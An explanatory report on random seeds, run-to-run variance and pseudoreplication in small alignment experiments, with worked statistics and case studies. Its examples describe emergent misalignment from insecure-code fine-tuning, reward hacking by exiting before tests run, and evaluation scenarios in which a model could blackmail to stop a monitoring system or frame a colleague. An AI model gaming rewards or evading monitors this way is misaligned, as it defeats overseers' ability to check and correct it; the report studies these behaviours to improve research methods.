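# Single-seed results and run-to-run variance in small alignment experiments

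## Training runs, random seeds and what they change

Training a neural network involves chance. The training program draws random starting values for new weights, shuffles the examples and, in some methods, samples the text that the model learns from. Two models trained with the same data and settings can therefore behave differently. This matters in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, because many alignment experiments are small and train only one model for each recipe they compare.

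In a hypothetical but typical case, a small team trains a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security holes. It then samples 1,000 answers to everyday questions, and a judge model marks 20% of them as misaligned, for example because they are deceptive or hostile to people. The original model scored 2%. The team reports that training on insecure code makes models misaligned. With 1,000 answers from each model, the sample is large enough to show that these two models differ. But the team trained only once. If it had trained again on the same examples in a different order, the resulting model might have scored 4%, 19% or 35%, and the team can't tell from its data which of these to expect.

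A *run* is one complete training from a fixed starting point, and it produces one trained model. The *seed* is the number that fixes a run's pseudo-random choices. A *condition* is one training recipe (data, settings, starting model), which a team can run many times with different seeds. The *misalignment rate* is the share of answers that the judge marks as misaligned. *Run-to-run variance* is the spread of a measured behavior, such as the misalignment rate, across runs of one condition. The team above has no estimate of this variance because it has a *single-seed result*, a finding that rests on one run per condition.

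### Fine-tuning, LoRA and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning starts from an existing model and a file of prompts with the desired answers. The program takes a batch of examples and computes a loss, which is high where the model gives the desired answers a low probability. It then uses the gradient to work out which way to move each weight to reduce the loss, moves the weights slightly that way and goes on to the next batch. The process can be short. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained on 5,400 code examples in batches of 128, so one pass through the data took 43 steps, and any difference between two such runs has to arise within those steps.

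LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights fixed. It adds a d × r matrix B and an r × k matrix A alongside a d × k weight matrix W, and the model computes with W + sBA, where s is a fixed scale. The rank r is small; Schreiber and Goldstein used 32. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on models of about 400 million weights. Full fine-tuning updated 396 million of them, and LoRA trained about 8 million new ones.

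In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program or another model gives each one a reward, and the update makes highly rewarded answers more probable, so no file of desired answers is needed. GRPO, a widely used variant, has the model write several answers to the same prompt and scores each against the others. Sometimes a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in how the program computes it instead of doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking.

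*Emergent misalignment* is broad misaligned behavior that appears after training on narrow bad data. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) described it in models fine-tuned to write insecure code, in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. A before-and-after comparison like the invented team's is not enough to establish it, because any fine-tuning can change a model's behavior slightly. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore trained a second model on secure code and counted only the difference between the two models. The choice of questions also affects the measured rate. They point out that the original work on GPT-4o found about 20% misaligned answers on eight questions its researchers had picked for showing interesting behavior, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

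### What the seed fixes

A pseudo-random number generator turns the seed into a long sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same sequence. The training program uses numbers from this sequence wherever the recipe calls for a random choice.

The random seed sets the starting values of any new weights. Full fine-tuning of a model that only writes text usually adds no new weights, but a classifier needs a new output layer. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) studied this with BERT, a language model of 340 million weights, to which they added an output layer of 2,048 weights. They used separate seeds for the new layer's starting values and for the order of the data, and trained every combination, with 625 runs on each of three datasets and 225 on a fourth. The new layer made up only 0.0006% of the model's weights, but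 its starting values contributed about as much to the spread of scores as the data order did.

With LoRA the random part is A. B starts at zero, so BA is zero too, and every run begins as exactly the same model. The seed makes itself felt at the first update. Write G for the gradient with respect to W. The gradient for B is then sGAᵀ, while the gradient for A is sBᵀG, which is still zero. After one plain gradient step of size η, the product sBA has gone from zero to −ηs²GAᵀA. Full fine-tuning would have changed W by −ηG. The extra factor AᵀA lets through only the part of the gradient that lies in the r directions spanned by the random rows of A, so two seeds pass on two different slices of the same gradient. (Optimizers in practical use rescale the step, but the dependence on A remains.)

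The seed also fixes the order of the examples and their grouping into batches. Order matters because the program computes each gradient at the weights produced by the earlier batches, so swapping two batches changes both gradients. Dropout, if used, adds more randomness by setting a new random selection of the network's internal values to zero at every step. Dodge and colleagues used a dropout rate of 10%, while Schreiber and Goldstein switched dropout off.

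Reinforcement learning adds another source of randomness, the sampled answers, and the differences it creates between runs compound. Supervised fine-tuning shows every run the same examples in a different order, whereas reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers. If a run happens to sample a rewarded trick at step 20, the update makes the trick more probable, so more samples at step 21 contain it and the next update strengthens it again. A run that never samples the trick can't reinforce it, so the two runs are soon training on different text.

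Many teams set one seed, often 42, for all their conditions. In Alderete and colleagues' experiments, two conditions with the same seed shared their batch order and the starting values of any new weights they had in common. Sharing a seed removes some accidental differences between conditions and helps others repeat the work, but the outcome may still be unrepresentative because it comes from a single draw.

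### Why the same seed can give different models

Repeating a run with the same seed does not guarantee the same model, because the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models. Just above 1, this format can only represent numbers about 0.0078 apart. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so adding 1 then gives 1.0078. Adding 1 and 0.0016 first gives a result that rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that rounds to 1 again.

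Graphics processors split long sums into pieces and add the pieces in parallel. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from September 2025, shows that when a model is only producing text, its results vary mostly because the sums are split differently, not because the pieces finish in a random order, as is commonly claimed. Given exactly the same batch of requests, the usual software returns the same numbers down to the last bit. But a server groups requests from many users, the size of the group varies with the load, and the software splits its sums differently for different sizes, so a user who sends the same prompt twice can get two different answers.

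The lab tested this by sending one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion weights. It set the temperature to zero, so the model always took the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). The 1,000 responses included 80 different texts. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab switched to routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

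Training has a further source of variation that text generation lacks. When computing gradients, the most common implementation of attention, a core operation of language models, adds up results in whatever order the processor's cores finish. A team can therefore get two different models from one seed, even on hardware it shares with no one. This does not always happen. Alderete and colleagues warn that their training is not exactly reproducible at a fixed seed, but when they retrained one fully fine-tuned model, its output probabilities exactly matched the original's on every test item.

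Reinforcement learning runs into both problems, because an inference engine writes the answers and a separate training program learns from them. The two programs round differently, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same answer. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, a run with no correction for this mismatch collapsed partway through training, while a run with a correction and a run in which the probabilities matched exactly both trained smoothly. Each setup was run only once, so the comparison is itself a single-seed result. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a popular inference engine, built on the lab's routines to offer deterministic text generation.

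In hosted fine-tuning, a team uploads its data and a company trains the model, so the team doesn't control the hardware or the arithmetic. According to OpenAI's fine-tuning reference, the same seed and job settings should produce the same results, but these "may differ in rare cases". If the team doesn't specify a seed, the service generates one.

The effect of rounding on a fixed model's scores is easy to overstate. Yuan and colleagues ran fixed models on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24 had a standard deviation of about 9 points, which is fewer than three of the test's 30 problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) reports a similar check of one small model on two processors. The output tokens differed in about 58%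 of calls in the main comparisons, but accuracy moved by at most one percentage point and none of the nine recomputed conclusions changed. In both studies the weights were fixed and only the text varied, whereas during training rounding differences also change the weights.

### How small differences grow

Each training step starts from the weights produced by the previous step, so a small difference in the weights at step 1 gives a slightly different gradient at step 2, which changes the weights again, and so on to the end of the run.

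Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured the effect of small weight changes with every other source of randomness removed. They trained a network up to a chosen moment, copied it, nudged the weights of one copy and trained both copies to the end on identical batches. Then they moved in a straight line from one set of final weights to the other and checked whether the loss rose. A rise means the two networks have settled in separate valleys of the loss. For a small image classifier starting from random weights, changing a single weight at the outset was enough to cause a rise. The same nudges had much less effect after only 0.5% of training. The distance between the copies did not grow exponentially, unlike in a textbook chaotic system.

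Most alignment experiments fine-tune an existing model. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than newly initialized ones, but their training runs could still diverge. In fine-tuned language models (versions of BERT and OLMo), Kwok and colleagues again found that earlier and larger perturbations made the copies diverge more. They also found that more pretraining sometimes made a model less stable.

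Networks in separate valleys can still behave alike, and the researchers deliberately trained theirs to similar levels of performance. But that similarity applies to the training task. When a team fine-tunes a model on insecure code, the loss measures only the code, so training pushes every run toward similar code but puts no such pressure on how the model answers a question about, say, a quarrel with a friend. Runs therefore seem to have more room to differ on the questions used in alignment studies.

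### Statistical terms, with an example

Suppose the invented team now does five training runs on its insecure code, and the resulting models score 14, 17, 20, 23 and 26% misaligned. It also does five runs on the same data with the worst examples removed, and those models score 8, 11, 14, 17 and 20%. The means are 20% and 14%.

The *standard deviation* describes how far single runs typically lie from their mean. For the first condition, the squared distances from 20 are 36, 9, 0, 9 and 36, which add up to 90. Dividing by the number of runs minus one gives 22.5, and the square root of that is 4.7 points. The standard deviation across runs of one condition is written σ_run, and both conditions in the example give the same estimate of it.

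The *standard error* describes how much the mean would typically vary if the team repeated all five runs. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 4.7/√5, or 2.1 points. A 95% *confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that contains the true mean in 95% of repetitions. With five runs, the interval extends 2.78 standard errors to either side of the measured mean, from 14.1% to 25.9%. With many runs, the multiplier falls to 1.96.

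The *p-value* is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two conditions had the same true mean. The observed difference is 6 points and its standard error is √(2.1² + 2.1²), or 3.0. The difference is therefore 2 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.08 in a standard t-test, above the customary threshold of 0.05. Whether the team should conclude that filtering does nothing depends on the test's *power*, the probability that it detects a true difference of a given size. If filtering really lowers the rate by 6 points and σ_run is 4.7, a test with five runs per condition will give a p-value below 0.05 only about 40% of the time.

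With a single run per condition, the team could not have calculated a standard deviation across runs. In three of the 25 possible pairings of one run from each condition, the filtered data would have looked more harmful.

### Why projects stop at one run

The most obvious reason for using few seeds is that each extra seed repeats every combination of model and condition. Schreiber and Goldstein tested 12 open models on two kinds of code with two seeds, which took 48 runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models of 21 to 36 billion weights on one machine with eight processors. They calculated that they would need about 11 seeds per condition to detect their largest effect and about 40 to detect one half that size, and they didn't have the resources for either. They did rerun one condition with new seeds, which they say took one additional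 run, and the results invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. Smaller models make many more repeats possible, and Dodge and colleagues were able to train BERT 2,100 times.

Deadlines also discourage repeat runs. In a project of a few weeks, processor time spent on a repeat can't be used to test a new condition, and a paper with six conditions looks fuller than one with two conditions run three times each. Repeats also cost money when training is hosted. A provider that charges by the amount of training text charges full price again for the same job with a new seed, and the team then has to pay for another 1,000 answers and for the judge that reads them.

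Researchers will soon be unable to add runs to some published results. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new organizations on May 7, 2026, and existing customers can't start new jobs from January 6, 2027.

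## The training run as the unit of evidence

The hypothetical team from the previous section has 1,000 answers from one model, 20% of them misaligned. If the team counts these as 1,000 independent trials, it gets a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. But the team wants to know what training on insecure code does, and it has run that training only once. *Pseudoreplication* is the mistake of treating many answers from one trained model as if they came from many training runs.

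The term "pseudoreplication" comes from ecology. Hurlbert (1984) coined it in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* for significance tests of a treatment that was applied only once, or whose repeats were not independent. He found the mistake in 27% of the 176 experimental studies he checked, and in 48% of those that used significance tests.

In one of his examples, a field has 52 beetles per square meter in one half and 50 in the other. An ecologist sprays one half with a herbicide that does not affect beetles, then counts beetles in both. With three samples from each half, a t-test wrongly finds an effect 6% of the time, close to the intended 5%. With 300 samples from each half, it does so 88% of the time. The halves already differed before the spraying, and taking more samples makes the test more likely to detect that difference, which is then wrongly attributed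 to the herbicide. If the ecologist instead sprays many small plots chosen at random, the error rate stays at 5% however many plots there are.

Models trained under the same condition differ from run to run. Suppose two conditions both produce models that give misaligned answers 20% of the time on average, with a standard deviation between runs (σ_run) of 5 percentage points, and a team trains one model under each. If the team treats each answer as an independent trial, it will find a significant difference between the conditions in about 22% of such comparisons with 100 answers per model, 63% with 1,000 and 88% with 10,000.

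Hurlbert writes that applying a treatment once is enough if the units are identical beforehand and stay identical afterwards except for the treatment's effect. Fine-tuning runs usually meet the first requirement because they start from exactly the same model, whereas no two halves of a field are ever the same. But they fail the second because data order, random starting values and rounding make them diverge during training.

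### What counts as one trial

In *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018) define the experimental unit as what researchers assign to a treatment, independently of other units, and the observational unit as what they measure. The sample size is the number of experimental units. In a fine-tuning study, the team assigns a recipe to a run and the judge scores answers, so the run is the experimental unit and the answer is an observational unit. Lazic and colleagues warn that no later analysis can correct for choosing the wrong experimental unit.

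The same conclusion follows from the quantity that such a study tries to estimate. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, define the effect of a change to a training recipe as the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it. An expected outcome is an average over what chance might have done differently, and one run is a single draw from that average. (They count the seeds as part of the recipe, so strictly their average covers only the randomness that seeds don't fix. A claim about insecure code has to average over seeds too, unless the team means it to hold only for seed 42.)

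König and colleagues also describe designs in which a single run supplies many units. To learn how training on a document affects a model's memory of it, researchers can put a random half of a set of documents into the training data and compare the model's loss on the two halves. Each document is then a unit with its own treatment and outcome. The main weakness is interference between units, since training on one document changes the weights the model uses for all of them and can affect their outcomes. The design does not work for emergent misalignment, because the insecure code acts on the whole model and leaves no untreated part for comparison.

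How much a team has to repeat depends on its claim. *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication* warns that repeated measurements of one mouse can produce false positives if the experiment is meant to support conclusions about other mice. Similarly, one trained model's answers are proper trials for a claim about that model alone, but even many training runs on one file of examples are not enough for a claim about insecure code in general. Lazic and colleagues give the example of a researcher who tries to find out whether outbred mice are smarter than inbred ones by testing many mice from one strain of each. The two strains may differ for some unrelated reason, so the researcher needs several strains of both kinds. Likewise, five runs on one file of insecure code measure the effect of that file, including any quirks in how the team made it.

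### The variance of a condition's mean

Let μ be the average misalignment rate over all the runs that a condition could produce. Run i has its own rate, μ + a_i, where a_i varies between runs with standard deviation σ_run. An answer scores 1 if the judge marks it as misaligned and 0 if not. The score of answer j from run i is then

y_ij = μ + a_i + e_ij

where e_ij is the answer's distance from its own run's rate, with standard deviation σ_answer.

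A team with R runs and n answers from each adds up R·n scores and divides by R·n. In that sum a_i appears n times, once for every answer from run i, so it contributes a_i/R to the mean. Each e_ij appears once and contributes e_ij/(R·n). Variances of independent quantities add, and dividing a quantity by some number divides its variance by the square of that number. The R run terms therefore add up to R·σ_run²/R², and the R·n answer terms to R·n·σ_answer²/(R·n)². This simplifies to

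variance of the mean = σ_run²/R + σ_answer²/(R·n)

The number of answers per run appears only in the second term. Sampling a million answers from one model therefore reduces that term to almost zero but leaves all of σ_run².

If each answer scores 0 or 1 and the average is 20%, σ_answer is √(0.2 × 0.8), or 40 points. If σ_run is 5 points, the mean score from one run with 1,000 answers has a variance of 25 + 1.6, so its standard error is 5.2 points. With five runs of 200 answers each, the judge still reads 1,000 answers, but the variance falls to 5 + 1.6 and the standard error to 2.6 points.

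| Runs | Answers per run | Standard error from answers alone | Full standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.4 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 200 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 50 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

At 64 answers per run, the sampling of answers and the variation between runs contribute equally to the error. Beyond several hundred, more answers from the same model add almost no evidence about the training.

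Survey statisticians express the same loss as a *design effect*, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, gives the formula as 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of answers per group and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same group. Here ρ is 25/(25 + 1,600), or about 0.015. Even with so small a correlation, the design effect for 1,000 answers is about 16, so 1,000 answers from one model carry as much information about the condition as 61 answers from 61 separate runs.

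The simplest remedy is to reduce each run to one number and do all the statistics on those numbers. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, recommends this to students who simulate a million network packets in one run and report a sample size of a million. With this method, the team doesn't need to estimate σ_run and σ_answer separately, because the spread of the run scores already reflects both, and so does the standard error computed from it.

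Treating repeated measurements of the same subject as independent can greatly change the result. In *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, Lazic (2010) draws two rats from a population with a mean of 50 and measures each ten times. Treating the 20 measurements as independent gives a 95% confidence interval from 32.9 to 40.2, which misses the true mean, and a p-value of 0.0000003 for the test of whether the mean is 50. Using each rat's average instead gives an interval from −46.3 to 119.4 and a p-value of 0.29. This interval is so wide that it is almost useless, but a sample of two rats doesn't justify a narrower one.

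### Shared prompts

The formula treats the answers from different runs as independent, but teams usually use the same prompts for every run. If those prompts provoke misaligned answers unusually often, every run scores too high, and averaging over runs doesn't remove the error. The choice of prompts adds σ_prompt²/K to the variance regardless of the number of runs, where K is the number of prompts and σ_prompt is the standard deviation of their misalignment rates.

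Suppose the team uses 50 prompts and σ_prompt is 20 points. The extra term is 400/50, or 8. Five runs with 200 answers each then have a standard error of 3.8 points instead of 2.6, and adding runs cannot bring it below 2.8. The answers' own variance falls from 1,600 to 1,200 because part of it came from differences between prompts. The extra term disappears if the team treats its 50 prompts as a fixed test and claims nothing about other prompts. It also shrinks when the team compares two conditions on the same prompts, since a provocative prompt tends to raise both rates. The remaining term reflects how much the difference between the two conditions varies from prompt to prompt.

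*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as a single unit. One of its measurements has 195 rows of data but only 75 units. This method gives a sound estimate of the sampling error for a given model. It doesn't account for variation between training runs (σ_run), because a study can count its prompts carefully and still have only one run per condition.

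### A study analyzed both ways

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports both a pooled and a run-level analysis of one experiment on emergent misalignment caused by reward hacking. A known remedy is inoculation prompting, in which a system prompt used during reinforcement learning describes hacking as acceptable, so that the model learns to hack without becoming broadly misaligned. Jose and Stastny tested whether training on documents before reinforcement learning could have the same effect. They generated about 56,000 synthetic documents that present reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in training environments, then used LoRA to train the open model Llama-3.3-70B on them.

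They then used GRPO to train models on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. A model could still pass by cheating, for instance by ending the program before any test ran. They did five runs per condition with the original model and four with the document-trained model. Each final model's misalignment score is the average of ten measures. Eight come from automated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior. The other two come from scenarios where the model can use blackmail to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague for a violation.

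Some runs never learned to hack, and their misalignment did not rise. A team that trained only one model might have gotten one of these runs and concluded that the environment was harmless. Jose and Stastny averaged the hacking and non-hacking runs separately, so their comparison is about models that learned to hack and does not measure the overall effect of the environment.

The documents backfired among models that learned to hack, where the document-trained ones were more misaligned on all ten measures. The error bars in the main figure come from evaluation samples pooled across the runs of each condition. *GYROval* uses Hurlbert's term "sacrificial pseudoreplication" for pooling repeated measurements as if they were independent. Here the runs were real replicates, and pooling their samples discarded the information about how the runs differed.

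Because the pooled bars can understate run-to-run variance, Appendix B repeats the comparison with one score per run. The four document-trained runs scored from 0.37 to 0.55 and the five runs without documents from 0.25 to 0.36, with a p-value of 0.008. The comparison with inoculation-prompted runs gave the same p-value. The appendix also repeats both comparisons without the blackmail scenario, which accounted for almost all of the document-trained model's extra misalignment before reinforcement learning. The p-values then rise to 0.016 and 0.024. On this reduced measure, learning to hack raised the document-trained model's score from 0.298 to 0.432 and the original model's from 0.265 to 0.298, so the gap was not all present before reinforcement learning.

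Even the run-level analysis does not repeat the document training. Jose and Stastny plot the document-trained model as a single model, and all four reinforcement learning runs apparently started from it, so they share any peculiarities of that round of training. Lazic and colleagues surveyed 200 animal studies with the same structure, in which researchers treated the parents and measured the offspring. Pups in a litter share any peculiarities of their mother, so the litter is the unit of analysis, but only 22% of the studies clearly used the correct unit. The p-value of 0.008 is therefore good evidence that this particular document-trained model turns out worse than the original, but weaker evidence about training on such documents in general. Jose and Stastny also trained two more models on diluted versions of the documents. Both scored above the original before any reinforcement learning,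 so the initial shift at least does not look like an accident of one run.

### How the permutation test works

The p-values in the appendix come from an exact permutation test. The null hypothesis is that the documents made no difference, which means that each of the nine runs would have scored the same under either label and that any four of them were equally likely to be labeled "document-trained". There are 9!/(4!·5!) = 126 ways to choose four runs out of nine. For each choice, the test computes the mean of the four minus the mean of the other five. The p-value is the share of these 126 differences that are at least as large as the real one, in either direction. The test is exact because it uses every choice instead of a random sample of them.

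The document-trained runs had the four highest scores, so no other choice of four runs could give as large a positive difference. Choosing the four lowest scores gives the largest negative difference, which must have been smaller in size because the reported p-value of 0.008 is 1/126. The real labeling always counts as one of the 126, so 1/126 is the smallest p-value possible with four runs against five. Without the blackmail scenario, the p-values are 2/126 and 3/126, so one and two other choices, respectively, gave differences at least as large in size as the real one.

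The test requires independent runs, which is why the shared document training matters. It does not assume that the scores follow a bell curve or require an estimate of σ_run. Readers need the individual scores as well as the p-value because the test is coarse. If all four document-trained runs had scored 0.9, the p-value would still have been 0.008.

### Resampling runs and answers

The *bootstrap* gives a range for the size of an effect, which a permutation test by itself does not. It treats the observed data as a stand-in for the population. In Krishnamachari's version, the researcher draws as many run scores as there are runs, with replacement, so some runs appear more than once and others not at all. They then take the mean, repeat this 10,000 times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the means.

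The *hierarchical bootstrap* adds a second stage of resampling. *Microglial depletion disrupts normal functional development of adult-born neurons*, a study of mouse brains, first draws mice with replacement and then draws 100 dendrites (branches of nerve cells) from each mouse. For trained models, the team would draw runs and then answers within each run. To get a p-value, it can count how often the resampled difference contradicts the hypothesis, as *Multimodal mismatch responses in mouse auditory cortex* does.

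Sources differ on what the second stage gains. *Neural encoding of linguistic features during natural sentence reading* justifies the method on the grounds that it keeps false positives low and retains more power than averaging. Hurlbert held that more elaborate nested analyses are no better at detecting treatment effects than an analysis of one average per unit. When every run has the same number of answers, Hurlbert seems right, because the run averages contain all the information in the data about the condition's mean. If a bootstrap finds more effects in such data, it is probably because its intervals are too narrow.

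Bootstrap intervals are too narrow when there are few runs. If there is only one run, every draw returns that run and only the answers vary, so the invented team's 20% would get an interval from about 17.5% to 22.5%, the same as if it had pooled its answers. With the team's five runs from the previous section, a bootstrap of the run scores gives 16.4% to 23.6%, compared with 14.1% to 25.9% for the standard t interval. Resampling 1,000 answers per run as well widens the bootstrap interval only slightly. The bootstrap slightly underestimates the variance in small samples, and it ignores the uncertainty in estimating σ_run from five runs. The run-level error bars in Jose and Stastny's appendix are bootstraps of four or five runs, so they are probably too narrow as well.

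Bootstrap p-values can be more misleading. Suppose a team has two runs per condition and there is no true difference. A third of the time, both runs of one condition will outscore both runs of the other by chance. Every resample of the runs then favors the same condition, and the bootstrap gives a p-value of zero.

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) developed the *multi-bootstrap* for experiments in which every run is tested on the same items. They pretrained BERT 25 times with different seeds and arranged the results in a table with a column for each run and a row for each test item. Each bootstrap draw samples columns and rows independently, both with replacement, and averages the cells they share. An item drawn twice therefore counts twice for every run. The hierarchical bootstrap instead resamples answers separately for each run, so the effect of an unlucky choice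 of items averages out across runs, when in reality it affects them all.

Sellam and colleagues applied the Multi-Bootstrap to gender bias, which they measured as the correlation between a model's handling of pronouns for 60 occupations and the actual share of women and men in those jobs. Across the 25 original models, the correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. After they continued training each model on text with swapped pronouns, the average fell from 0.42 to 0.26. The two sets of scores overlapped, but each model could be paired with its earlier version. Resampling each pair together cancels much of the difference between seeds, and the p-value was 0.001.

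They also trained 25 new models on the swapped text from the start, which lowered the average further, to 0.19. These models had no partners, so the method resampled each condition's runs independently. The p-value for the further drop was 0.005 when resampling only the runs, 0.053 when resampling only the occupations, and 0.132 when resampling both. Ignoring either source of error would therefore have led to too much confidence in the result.

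When training has two stages, the multi-bootstrap averages over the second-stage runs and resamples only the first-stage runs. Sellam and colleagues trained five classifiers on top of each BERT model and averaged their results into one score per model. The same rule would average Jose and Stastny's four document-trained runs into a single score, leaving nothing to resample.

The proof behind the multi-bootstrap assumes many runs and many test items, and few alignment experiments have close to 25 runs. With four or five runs, its intervals have the same weakness as the hierarchical bootstrap's. If the baseline is a single model, Sellam and colleagues recommend computing an interval for the other condition and reporting where the baseline falls relative to it, without claiming how much the baseline would vary across runs.

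## Run-to-run variation in reinforcement learning

A team that has trained only one model can't estimate σ_run from its own data, so it has to use a value from experiments with repeated training runs. Researchers have long run such experiments in reinforcement learning, first with simulated robots and more recently with language models that solve mathematics problems. Large variation is also easiest to explain in reinforcement learning, because the model generates the data it learns from.

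### How early luck changes later training

GRPO has the model write a group of answers to one prompt and gives each answer an *advantage*, which sets how strongly the update raises or lowers its probability:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure 0. If one of eight answers succeeds, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33. The successful answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If four succeed, the advantages are +1 and −1. A rare success is therefore reinforced much more strongly than a common one. If all eight answers fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group.

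Learning a new behavior with this kind of reward therefore has to wait for the first success. Suppose a model stumbles on a rewarded trick once in 1,000 answers, and each training step uses one group of eight. The first success takes 125 steps on average, but the wait varies enormously. About one run in 20 finds the trick within seven steps, and about one in 20 still hasn't found it after 370. If training stops at step 200, 20% of runs will never have seen the trick rewarded. A team that trains one model then has a one-in-five chance of concluding that this environment doesn't teach the trick. (Larger batches shorten the wait. With 64 groups per step, it averages 2.5 steps.)

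Each rewarded use of the trick makes the next use more likely, so a head start grows. A run that found the trick at step 10 can be using it in most answers while another run has not yet found it. The slower run may catch up if training goes on long enough, so the spread between runs depends partly on when the team stops training.

Runs can also settle permanently on different solutions. Cao, Wen and Chen (2026) point out in *When Correct Solutions Repeat* that every correct answer in a group has the same advantage, so if two methods both earn full reward, one used in 12 answers gets four times the total reinforcement of one used in three. Once nearly every answer succeeds, the rewards within most groups are equal and the updates fade, which leaves the run with whichever method had become more common.

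Some of the successes that start this process are flukes. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, took a model's correct answers to moderately difficult mathematics problems and located 32-token passages where the model had been either confident or uncertain about what to write next. They cut each answer off just before such a passage and had the model finish it 64 times. With a 4-billion-parameter model, 58% of the new endings were correct when the cut came before a confident passage and 39% when it came before an uncertain one. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 63% and 42%. Standard GRPO gives every token of a successful answer the same advantage, so it reinforces lucky choices along with reliable steps. Another run that made a different choice at the same point may have no success to reinforce.

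The waiting problem can stop learning almost completely. In *WinDOM*, Li Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-weight model to click on the right part of a computer screen. When they applied GRPO directly to the original model, most of the early reward signal came from whether the output was in a readable format, and accuracy never exceeded 30% on screens like those in training. The original model scores 70% on that test in their main results, so this training made it worse. Their successful runs began with a short period of supervised training.

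### Simulated robots

Before language models, researchers in deep reinforcement learning often compared algorithms on simulated bodies such as HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and Hopper, a single leg that has to hop forward. The *return* is the total reward in one attempt. The network usually starts from random weights, so it learns everything it can do during its own training run.

In *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017) studied two common algorithms. TRPO (trust region policy optimization) limits how far each update can change the agent's behavior, and DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) learns from a store of past experience. After tuning the settings, they trained each algorithm ten times with different seeds, split the ten runs at random into two groups of five and plotted each group's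 average learning curve. For TRPO on HalfCheetah, the two curves were clearly separated even though only the seeds differed, and they reported t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. The same procedure on Hopper gave p = 0.18.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) made the HalfCheetah result well known. It describes the same design and gives the same t and p values to four decimal places, so the two papers almost certainly report one experiment and should count as one piece of evidence.

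The p-value probably overstates how unusual the difference was. A single t-test of five runs against five with a t of −9.09 would give a p-value of about 0.00002, not 0.0016. Henderson and colleagues describe the figures as an average of t-tests across all of training, so they presumably ran a test at many points on the curve, then averaged the t-values and the p-values separately. A run that is ahead at iteration 2,000 is usually still ahead at iteration 2,001, so these tests, which all compare the same ten runs, add little independent evidence.

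Twice the average of valid p-values is itself a valid p-value, however closely the tests are related, so averaging alone would not be a serious problem. Doubling the average here would give 0.0032. What each test counted as a trial matters more. Neither paper specifies this for the split, but for another comparison Islam and colleagues ran a t-test "on the sample rollouts", meaning individual attempts by the trained agents. If they did the same here, the test was pseudoreplicated.

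All ten runs came from one condition, so the null hypothesis was true by construction, and a valid test would give a p-value as low as this split's 0.0016 in only about one random split in 600. Either this split was a rare accident, or the researchers chose a striking one to show, or the test gave too small a p-value. An exact permutation test on the ten runs could not have given a p-value below 2/252, or 0.008, and would have given that only if the five best runs had all landed in the same group. The experiment shows that averages of five runs can differ visibly by chance, but it is poor evidence that they often differ by enough to give a p-value near 0.0016.

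Henderson and colleagues' other results show that the size of the variation depends heavily on the algorithm and the task. DDPG on HalfCheetah had an average return of 5,037 with a 95% interval from 3,664 to 6,574, or about 29% either way. TRPO on Hopper averaged 2,965 with an interval from 2,854 to 3,076, which is less than 4% either way. These are bootstrap intervals, apparently from five runs each, so they are probably too narrow. Returns also differed between three implementations of TRPO with the same network size, which averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah. That is a difference between conditions and not between seeds, but it means that two teams that both report running TRPO may not have run the same procedure.

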